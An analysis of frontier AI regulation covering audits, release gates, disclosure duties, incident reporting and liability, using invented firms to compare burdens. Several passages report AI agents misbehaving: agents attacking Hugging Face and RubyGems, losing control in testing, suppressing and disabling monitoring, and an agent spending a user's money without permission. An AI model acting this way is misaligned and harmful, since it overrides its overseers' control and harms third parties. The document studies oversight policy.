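Suppose a lab tests how much its new model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, and the model scores 70 out of 100. The lab's published safety policy requires extra safeguards at 80. If the law only requires labs to test their own models and report the results, the lab publishes the score and releases the model.

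If the law also lets outsiders run the test, they may prompt the model more skilfully and get 85. That score is awkward for the lab, but a duty to undergo testing does not oblige it to act on the result. In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The labs had agreed to the tests voluntarily and kept the decision to release.

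An audit of whether the lab followed its own policy makes the threshold of 85 more binding, because the auditor will report missing safeguards. But the lab can raise the threshold to 90, publish its reasons and pass the audit. Anthropic could have withdrawn its pause pledge in February 2026 and still received a clean audit, as long as it followed each version of its policy while that version applied.

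The strongest testing requirement is a release gate, which blocks a model's release if it fails a test. Suppose a lab's model scores 85 on a test where lower scores are safer. If a regulator sets the maximum passing score at 75, the lab has to add safeguards and try again. If the lab sets the maximum itself, it can choose one above 85 and release the model unchanged. A gate at 95 would bind this lab less than a duty to publish its embarrassing score, so the ranking of testing requirements by strength holds only when the pass marks are similar.

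### Illinois and California

The law firm Akerman points out that the laws of California and New York have no clear way yet to check that a lab follows its own published safety framework. Illinois added its audit to fill that gap. It copied most of its other duties from those two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates the governor's signature, requires a lab above the revenue threshold to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The lab must show the auditor whatever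 the audit reasonably requires, without redactions, but it may forbid copying and note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the lab has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the lab's internal controls. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, whether the lab skipped the audit or broke its own framework. The higher maximum is what Firm A, the larger of the two invented firms, earns in about 40 minutes.

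The Illinois text makes a lab's promises enforceable, but the lab chooses them and may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not let the state hold back a model because of a bad audit.

California lets AI developers choose whether to hire outside assessors. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods for assessing AI systems. The legislature removed a clause from early drafts that would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, so developers have less reason to seek assessment.

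A companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody outside the register may sell audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California has therefore decided to regulate the auditors of frontier labs before requiring the labs to have audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

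### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. The code calls for outside evaluators as well as the company's own, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified outside evaluators and found none.

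Companies that sign the code set their own limit on acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge, and promise to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. A failed evaluation therefore stops the release, so the code is stricter than Illinois's law on that point. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Act's rules on these models, which for A would be $1.2 billion. It can also restrict or recall a model.

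### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any state law. It sorts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each. The dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model; incident reports |
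| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The federal FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's bill has the same deadlines but a narrower definition, under which a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Under the FRONTIER Act, either a loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters would be enough. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could more easily have qualified under the federal bill.

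The yearly audit resembles Illinois's, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every lab's framework. The penalty is much heavier, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A lab that skipped its audit for a year could owe $365 million, which is 0.9% of A's annual revenue and 61% of B's.

The largest labs would also need a verifier, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. The statute sets the standard the verifier applies, so a lab could not rewrite it. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both.

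A useful product may meet that standard easily. If a verifier compared expected values, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass as long as its benefits exceeded $1 billion. A's customers pay it $40 billion a year, and most of them presumably get at least their money's worth.

A lab that failed the assessment would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The bill lists refusing access and failing to respond as punishable violations, but not rejecting the verifier's advice. The Commerce Department might close that gap in its regulations. Otherwise the lab could publish a bad report with redactions and carry on without following the advice.

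The government could stop a model only if the danger was imminent. A verifier that found such a danger would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing the suspension would require a fresh finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

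| Rule | Who sets the pass mark | What a failure leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The lab | Publication and a fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California assessment | The organisation the lab hires, within state criteria | Nothing that the law requires |
| EU code | The lab, subject to the Commission | The lab holds the model back; the Commission can fine it |
| FRONTIER Act audit | The lab, above a federal minimum | Publication and a fine of up to $1 million a day |
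| FRONTIER Act verifier | Congress, as the verifier interprets it | Advice, or a possible suspension if the danger is imminent |

### Promises, and what had happened by December

The chief executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia) signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. The accord imposes no costs on smaller rivals that did not sign it, so it also does little to protect the signatories from competition, unless customers start to demand the same audits from every company.

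Anthropic and OpenAI made a more unusual promise that month, to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a lab all year could notice within days that staff had stopped running a test, whereas a yearly auditor might find out months later. The promise binds a lab more tightly if evaluators can publish their findings without its permission and if the lab cannot dismiss them.

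No American lab had undergone a legally required safety audit by December 2026, since the earliest are due in 2028. The Associated Press's December account of the accord mentions no audit completed under it. California had not yet written its criteria for verification organisations, and SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By then, the EU's evaluation duties already applied.

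The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Trahan's revised version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, as Lau and colleagues describe. Those audits would examine work done before any release.

### What an audit costs

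Suppose a yearly audit, including the lab's own staff time, costs $10 million, the same as the earlier hypothetical rule. That is 0.025% of A's revenue and 1.67% of B's. The audit hardly binds A unless the auditors find a problem.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers would reduce B's disadvantage only slightly. B's revenue over three years is at most $1.8 billion, so B would need the audit (if it had spent $1 billion on AI development) but not the licensed verifier. If the verifier cost A another $50 million a year, A's burden would rise to 0.15% of revenue. A would have to spend $667 million a year to match B's burden as a share of revenue. Exempting B from the audit would do far more for competition than adding duties for A, but B's models might be nearly as dangerous.

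### Evidence from company accounts

Congress set a similar audit rule for companies' finances in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate, and then an outside auditor to check those controls. As with Illinois's audit, the auditor examines the company's procedures, and the company pays for the audit.

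Small companies, those with less than $75 million of shares in the hands of outside investors, did not have to comply at first, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit. The threshold let researchers compare companies just above it with otherwise similar companies just below it. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that the companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but that the cost of compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

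The cost seems to have fallen since then. In 2007 the body that regulates auditors replaced its original standard with a less exhaustive one. The US Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, looked at companies that had lost their exemption, usually because they had grown. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, not counting the time of its own staff.

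Some companies avoided the rule by staying small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the exemption threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which kept their market value down. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found clusters of companies just below several regulatory thresholds, including this one, and used the size of the clusters to estimate what companies would give up to avoid the rules. They estimated that the disclosure and governance rules they studied, which include section 404, cost the median listed company the equivalent of 4.1% of its market value, but concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

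*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in later earnings because some of them did not fix weaknesses in their controls. This suggests that a small company can be worse off with the exemption.

These studies support part of the critics' case. An audit rule burdens small companies more, and some will limit their growth to avoid it, but the effect on the number of competitors looks fairly small. Accounting differs from AI, though, because the United States already had large accounting firms and agreed standards by 2002.

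### Too few auditors

Illinois will require an auditor that understands frontier models and has no financial interest in the lab. Few organisations can meet both conditions, since a good way to learn how frontier models fail is to work for a company that builds them. If demand exceeds supply, the price of an audit rises for every lab and takes a larger share of B's revenue than of A's. A can also sign a long contract with the best auditor, so that B has to wait. This fits what Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs.

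The FRONTIER Act would not require the largest labs to have a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for a client. The bill would also require a yearly study of how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out. The delay would protect labs from a duty they cannot meet, but it could last for years. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator has the same weakness.

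Rules that make auditors trustworthy tend to reduce their number. From 2029, California will bar auditors who are not on its register, although licensed accountants will have an easier route onto it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. In return, it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations would risk approving a frontier model without that immunity, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main incentive for verifiers to be careful.

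### Tests that suit the leading labs

Mandatory testing requires someone to define a good safety test, and the leading labs have the most experience. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but for frontier AI, few such standards exist outside the labs' own methods. If one lab's methods become the standard, that lab changes nothing, while a competitor has to rebuild its testing to match, even if its own approach was just as good.

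The disadvantage would be greatest for a company whose product doesn't work the way a test assumes. For example, a test might assume that a lab can cut off customers who misuse its model, but a lab can't do that, or recall the model, once people have downloaded it.

California's SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The competitors should stop any one lab from writing the rules to suit its own product, but they may agree on methods that they all already use and newcomers do not. The agency may consult start-ups but does not have to include them in the working groups. The FRONTIER Act has a better safeguard, because each verifier would propose its own methods and would have to be independent of the AI industry. B could then look for a verifier whose methods suited its model, if there were more than one.

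### Adding a release gate

An audit starts to resemble a licence when a bad result can delay a release. The table adds delays to the $10 million audit, with a two-month delay costing each firm 5% of a year's revenue, as in the licensing example.

| Invented rule | Firm A's burden | Firm B's burden |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 0.025% | 1.67% |
| Audit, and one release in five waits two months | 1.0% | 2.7% |
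| Audit, and every release waits two months | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| The same, but B waits a third month for an auditor | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Approval of every model, from the licensing example | 5.1% | 10% |

Holding up every release for two months multiplies A's burden by about 200, but the gap between the firms stays at 1.6 percentage points because the delay takes the same share of revenue from each. On these numbers, a gate binds a lab much more tightly without giving it any extra protection from competitors. The gap widens when B has to queue for an auditor, and it would widen further if the lab had to prepare a $30 million case for its model's safety instead of a $10 million audit.

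A testing rule that blocks only models with a new dangerous ability could slow A more than B, because A would usually reach each ability first, and B could then copy A's safeguards and pass at once. Being first to apply for a licence can slow A more than B for the same reason.

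## Transparency and disclosure duties

A transparency duty, unlike a release gate, lets a lab release any model it likes. California and New York built their laws around such duties. The EU's code of practice includes a version under which labs send most of the documents to the regulator instead of the public.

### What a lab has to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a lab above the revenue threshold to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how the lab manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human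 supervision, or by escaping control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the lab decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects its models from theft and how it handles the risks of using them internally. The law does not prescribe any particular threshold or safeguard, but the lab must follow its framework and review it every year. If the lab makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

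By the day it releases a new model, the lab must also publish the results of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. The system cards that labs already publish with new models can satisfy this duty. For models it uses internally, the lab sends the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. It may black out trade secrets and security details in anything it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years.

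Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, in the final text of the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies most of California's requirements. But it requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, rather than how it "approaches" them. New York also makes large labs file a statement identifying their main owners, renew it every two years and share the cost of the state office that administers the law. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature.

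Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of adopting it. They must also send it a full report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. They publish only summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore read material that Californians cannot, but the European public may see less than Californians do.

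### What a lab has to report

A Californian lab has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four events qualify:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the lab loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
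- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York uses the same list but gives the lab only 72 hours to report, starting when it has good reason to believe an incident has happened. The EU code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health or property.

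| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Full copy to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Full copy to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
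| Who can seek a fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

Neither state law lets members of the public sue a lab for missing a deadline or breaking its framework. New York's law expressly rules out such suits. In Europe, companies that build products on a model may complain to the Commission, which decides whether to act.

The state fines apply only to labs with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $450 million in revenue that fails to report an incident breaks the law in both states but owes no fine under these provisions. New York's new office can separately charge a large lab $1,000 a day, but only for a missing or false ownership statement.

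### How large the fines are

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, called California's penalties relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act, according to *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). New York's maximum penalties were originally ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The table shows the largest fine for a single violation as a share of annual revenue for the two invented firms.

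| Largest fine | Firm A ($40 billion) | Firm B ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.17% |
| New York, $3 million | 0.0075% | 0.5% |
| New York's original text, $30 million | 0.075% | 5% |
| EU | 3% | About 3% |

To fine A 1% of its revenue, California would have to prove 400 violations and win the maximum penalty for each. Any real constraint on A therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as damage to its reputation or a different lawsuit.

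### When a lab breaks its own policy

Disclosure could bind a lab by turning its published promises into legal duties. In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as high risk but, according to the group, had not put those safeguards in place.

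OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. If a court accepted that reading, it would find no violation. Even if the court rejected it, SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case over the release.

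The dispute shows a weakness in requiring labs to follow policies they write themselves. Suppose one lab promises two independent security tests before every release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If each skips a test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A careful lawyer would advise the first lab to make its promise vaguer. The law would allow this if the lab published the change and a justification, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge. New York's requirement for detail may limit such changes, if its new office is willing to reject vague frameworks.

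### The Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the most serious known incident of 2026 involving a frontier lab. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, so OpenAI had no duty under that law to report it. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury. OpenAI itself announced the attack. The EU code's five-day reporting deadline might have applied, because one of the models involved was already on the market, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

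A reporting deadline also has little effect if the lab doesn't know what its models are doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a lab with poor monitoring gets more time. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

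OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This episode is harder to judge because, although it resembles the deception category in SB 53, it would count only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the lab makes that judgement first. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one for this episode, or whether any lab has reported late. California will publish anonymous totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

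### What happened after OpenAI disclosed it

Although OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, the consequences are the best evidence so far of how disclosure can affect a lab. Members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after the announcement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

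Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, failing to follow its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 prohibits false statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, but the complaint's title page cites only two older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Those laws let a court do more than SB 53, whose enforcement section provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

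He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it found 400, the penalties would reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted one for each user OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, they would reach $2.5 billion.

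OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. Bonta has already used two of the company's disclosures as evidence against it, the October report about disabled monitoring and a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

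A lab that watched this happen might decide to publish less. That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, since a lab that must report an incident can't avoid trouble by keeping quiet. A subpoena also doesn't always get more out of a lab than a reporting duty would. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

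### Customers, investors and other plaintiffs

Shareholders read a company's accounts because their own money is at risk. Readers of a safety framework are usually in a different position, since most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have been the lab's customers. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts has little selfish reason to leave a supplier with weak safeguards against biological weapons, though it may care more about an agent that breaks into other companies' servers. Investors have a more direct interest, because a catastrophe or a court order could cost them a great deal, but the publicly known pressure on OpenAI in 2026 came largely from officials.

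Disclosure could also help people who sue a lab for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what the rest of its industry did. In a 1932 case, a court found the owners of a tugboat at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A plaintiff could similarly use one lab's published framework to show that another lab had skipped a cheap and well-known precaution.

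Kierans and colleagues argue, citing research on nuclear operators, that thorough documentation also reduces a careful company's exposure to lawsuits, so a lab with good practices might gain from publishing them. Their examples come from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and it is not yet clear how a court would treat an AI lab's framework.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 gives lab employees stronger rights than it gives the public. A lab may not punish a safety employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee punished this way can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large labs must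 also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and normally share the complaints with their directors every quarter.

California's special whistleblower protection may bind a lab more tightly than the fines, because employees can see whether the lab follows its framework. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices a skipped test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The special protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and New York's act has no equivalent section. California's attorney general is due to publish the first totals of complaints under the provision in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

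### How much is new for a leading lab

Both legislatures acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks. They acted because the frameworks were inconsistent and some developers disclosed too little. For a lab with a detailed framework, the new burdens are mainly incident reports, confidential summaries about internal use, and legal risk if it breaks its published commitments. Brundage also wanted minimum risk thresholds and rigorous outside evaluations, which would have limited the labs' freedom to choose their own standards.

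The law therefore binds a leading lab weakly, unless the lab wants to hide an incident that meets the law's definition or secretly break a specific promise.

### What disclosure costs A and B

If writing the documents, filing the reports and paying lawyers to check them costs $2 million a year, that is 0.005% of A's revenue and 0.33% of B's. The gap is only a third of a percentage point, compared with 1.6 points for the hypothetical audit. B can also save money by reading A's framework online and copying the useful parts, which it can't do with an audit.

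Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 could lead to 50 state compliance regimes that start-ups can't afford, Nolan reports. If each state cost B $2 million, B would pay $100 million, or 17% of its revenue. The same amount would be 0.25% of A's revenue. But New York copied most of California's text, and Illinois copied most of both states' texts. If the first state costs $2 million and each of the other 49 adds $100,000, B pays $6.9 million, or 1.15% of its revenue. McCune's warning therefore depends on the states writing very different laws. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, said the law's thresholds make the worry about start-ups overblown.

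The costs would grow if lawmakers added duties beyond disclosure, such as the monitoring and cybersecurity requirements that OpenAI asked California for in August 2026. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said such rules could give OpenAI a moat but might also be necessary. A rival couldn't avoid the cost of security work by copying a document, and OpenAI said that strengthening its own security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

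### When disclosure drove companies away

The closest natural experiment is a rule change on the OTC Bulletin Board, an American electronic system that quoted the shares of companies too small for the main exchanges. Many of these companies did not file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In January 1999 the SEC approved a rule that required companies to file to stay on the board, and the board phased it in between July 1999 and June 2000.

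Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic consequences of SEC disclosure regulation*, found that more than 2,600 companies left the OTC Bulletin Board rather than comply with a rule that required only disclosure. They were about three-quarters of the companies that had not previously been filing reports. The cost of complying burdened smaller companies most.

Companies that had already been filing saw their share prices rise, and their shares became permanently easier to trade. Shares in the companies that started filing also became easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz thought one company's disclosure benefited others, perhaps because investors trusted the whole board more once the companies that didn't file had gone. A leading AI lab that voluntarily published its framework is in a similar position to the existing filers, and could gain from a disclosure law at almost no cost to itself if the law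 made customers trust the industry more.

Most of the companies that left could still trade their shares on the Pink Sheets, a less regulated market, so the study measures how many companies avoided the rule, not how many it put out of business. Some owners may have objected more to revealing their accounts than to the expense. Because companies chose whether to comply, it is harder to separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between those that complied and those that left. Share prices in 1999 and 2000 were also unusually volatile.

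The companies on the board were also tiny by AI standards. A duty costing $2 million would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million, and the company might well avoid the duty if it could. California and New York exempt companies of that size from nearly all of the work. B, with 30 times as much revenue, would have a much weaker reason to leave.

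## Strict and negligence liability

If a lab's model injures someone, liability law decides whether the lab has to pay, even if the lab published a safety framework, followed it and reported every incident on time. American courts mostly ask whether the lab was negligent. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains that they reserve strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

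### How much care a lab would take

Suppose a lab's models could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and the lab can make it less likely by spending more on testing, monitoring and security. The table uses invented numbers to show the lab's average yearly cost, which is its spending on care plus the chance of the accident times what it would have to pay. The middle columns are for Firm A, which could pay in full, and the last two are for a lab with equally dangerous models but only $2 billion in assets. Under negligence, the courts treat spending $60 million a year as reasonable care.

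| Spending on care | Chance of accident | A, strict | A, negligence | $2 billion lab, strict | $2 billion lab, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $400m | $400m | $80m | $80m |
| $30m | 2% | $230m | $230m | $70m | $70m |
| $60m | 1% | $160m | $60m | $80m | $60m |
| $120m | 0.7% | $190m | $120m | $134m | $120m |

A spends $60 million under either rule, which is also the best amount for society, since it makes the total of care and expected harm as small as possible. Shavell shows that this holds generally. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm, society wants the lowest value of

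x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability the firm pays exactly that sum, so it chooses the same *x*. Under negligence it pays only *x* if it meets the standard and the whole sum if it doesn't, so it does just enough to meet the standard. Strict liability costs A $100 million more a year on average, because A also pays for accidents that happen despite its care.

The two rules lead to different behaviour once courts know less than the table assumes. Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence it must also decide what reasonable care would have been and whether the lab took it. If judges treated the industry's usual spending of $30 million as reasonable care, A would spend $30 million and the accident would be twice as likely as it should be. Courts also can't see every precaution. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and for a lab it might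 be how seriously engineers take an odd entry in a log. Strict liability gives the lab a reason to take these precautions too. When firms can't predict how a court will judge them, negligence can instead make them overspend on care to avoid being found negligent.

Negligence also does little to limit how many risky activities a careful lab takes on. Suppose A could launch another product that would earn $100 million a year before safety costs, require $60 million a year in safety spending, and still carry a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion accident. Launching it would cost society $60 million a year on average. Under negligence A would make $40 million a year and go ahead, whereas under strict liability it would lose that $60 million on average itself and drop the idea.

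### Labs that cannot pay

The lab with $2 billion in assets behaves differently because it could not pay for most of the harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Under strict liability it spends only $30 million on care, since spending another $30 million would reduce its expected payments by just $20 million. Under negligence it still spends $60 million, because meeting the standard frees it from paying any damages. Shavell points out that negligence can therefore work better than strict liability when a firm is moderately short of assets. With $1 billion in assets, the lab would spend nothing on care under either rule.

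A could not pay the full damages from an engineered epidemic, so if one could do $1 trillion of harm, A would ignore almost all of that loss when deciding how careful to be.

### When safety regulation works better

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell compared liability with rules that tell firms what precautions to take. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

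Liability lets labs choose their own precautions, which is an argument for it because labs usually know their models better than officials do. But their knowledge has limits, since according to California, OpenAI did not know about the July attack until Hugging Face told it.

A lab can usually pay for everyday accidents but may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which favours liability for the former and regulation for the latter. The same lab can cause both. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), and OpenAI could easily refund that. In Shavell's theory, customers pay less for a product they know is risky, so the market already gives a lab some reason to protect them, though it protects strangers far less.

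Victims also have to know whom to sue. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to pause new sign-ups. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", and OpenAI said it was investigating. If the names had been less revealing, RubyGems might never have identified a possible defendant.

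Liability costs almost nothing to administer until someone suffers harm, which is an advantage when accidents are rare. Estimates that Shavell cites suggest that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time then cost at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell concluded that society should mostly leave ordinary accidents to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI produces both kinds of risk, so his argument supports using both tools. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that combining them generally works better than either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes avoid paying damages.

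### Weil's case for strict liability

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should mostly be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil of Touro Law replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should have a bigger role because it deals directly with the main problem, which is that labs profit from risky models while other people bear much of the danger. Liability, he argued, would make the labs bear it themselves.

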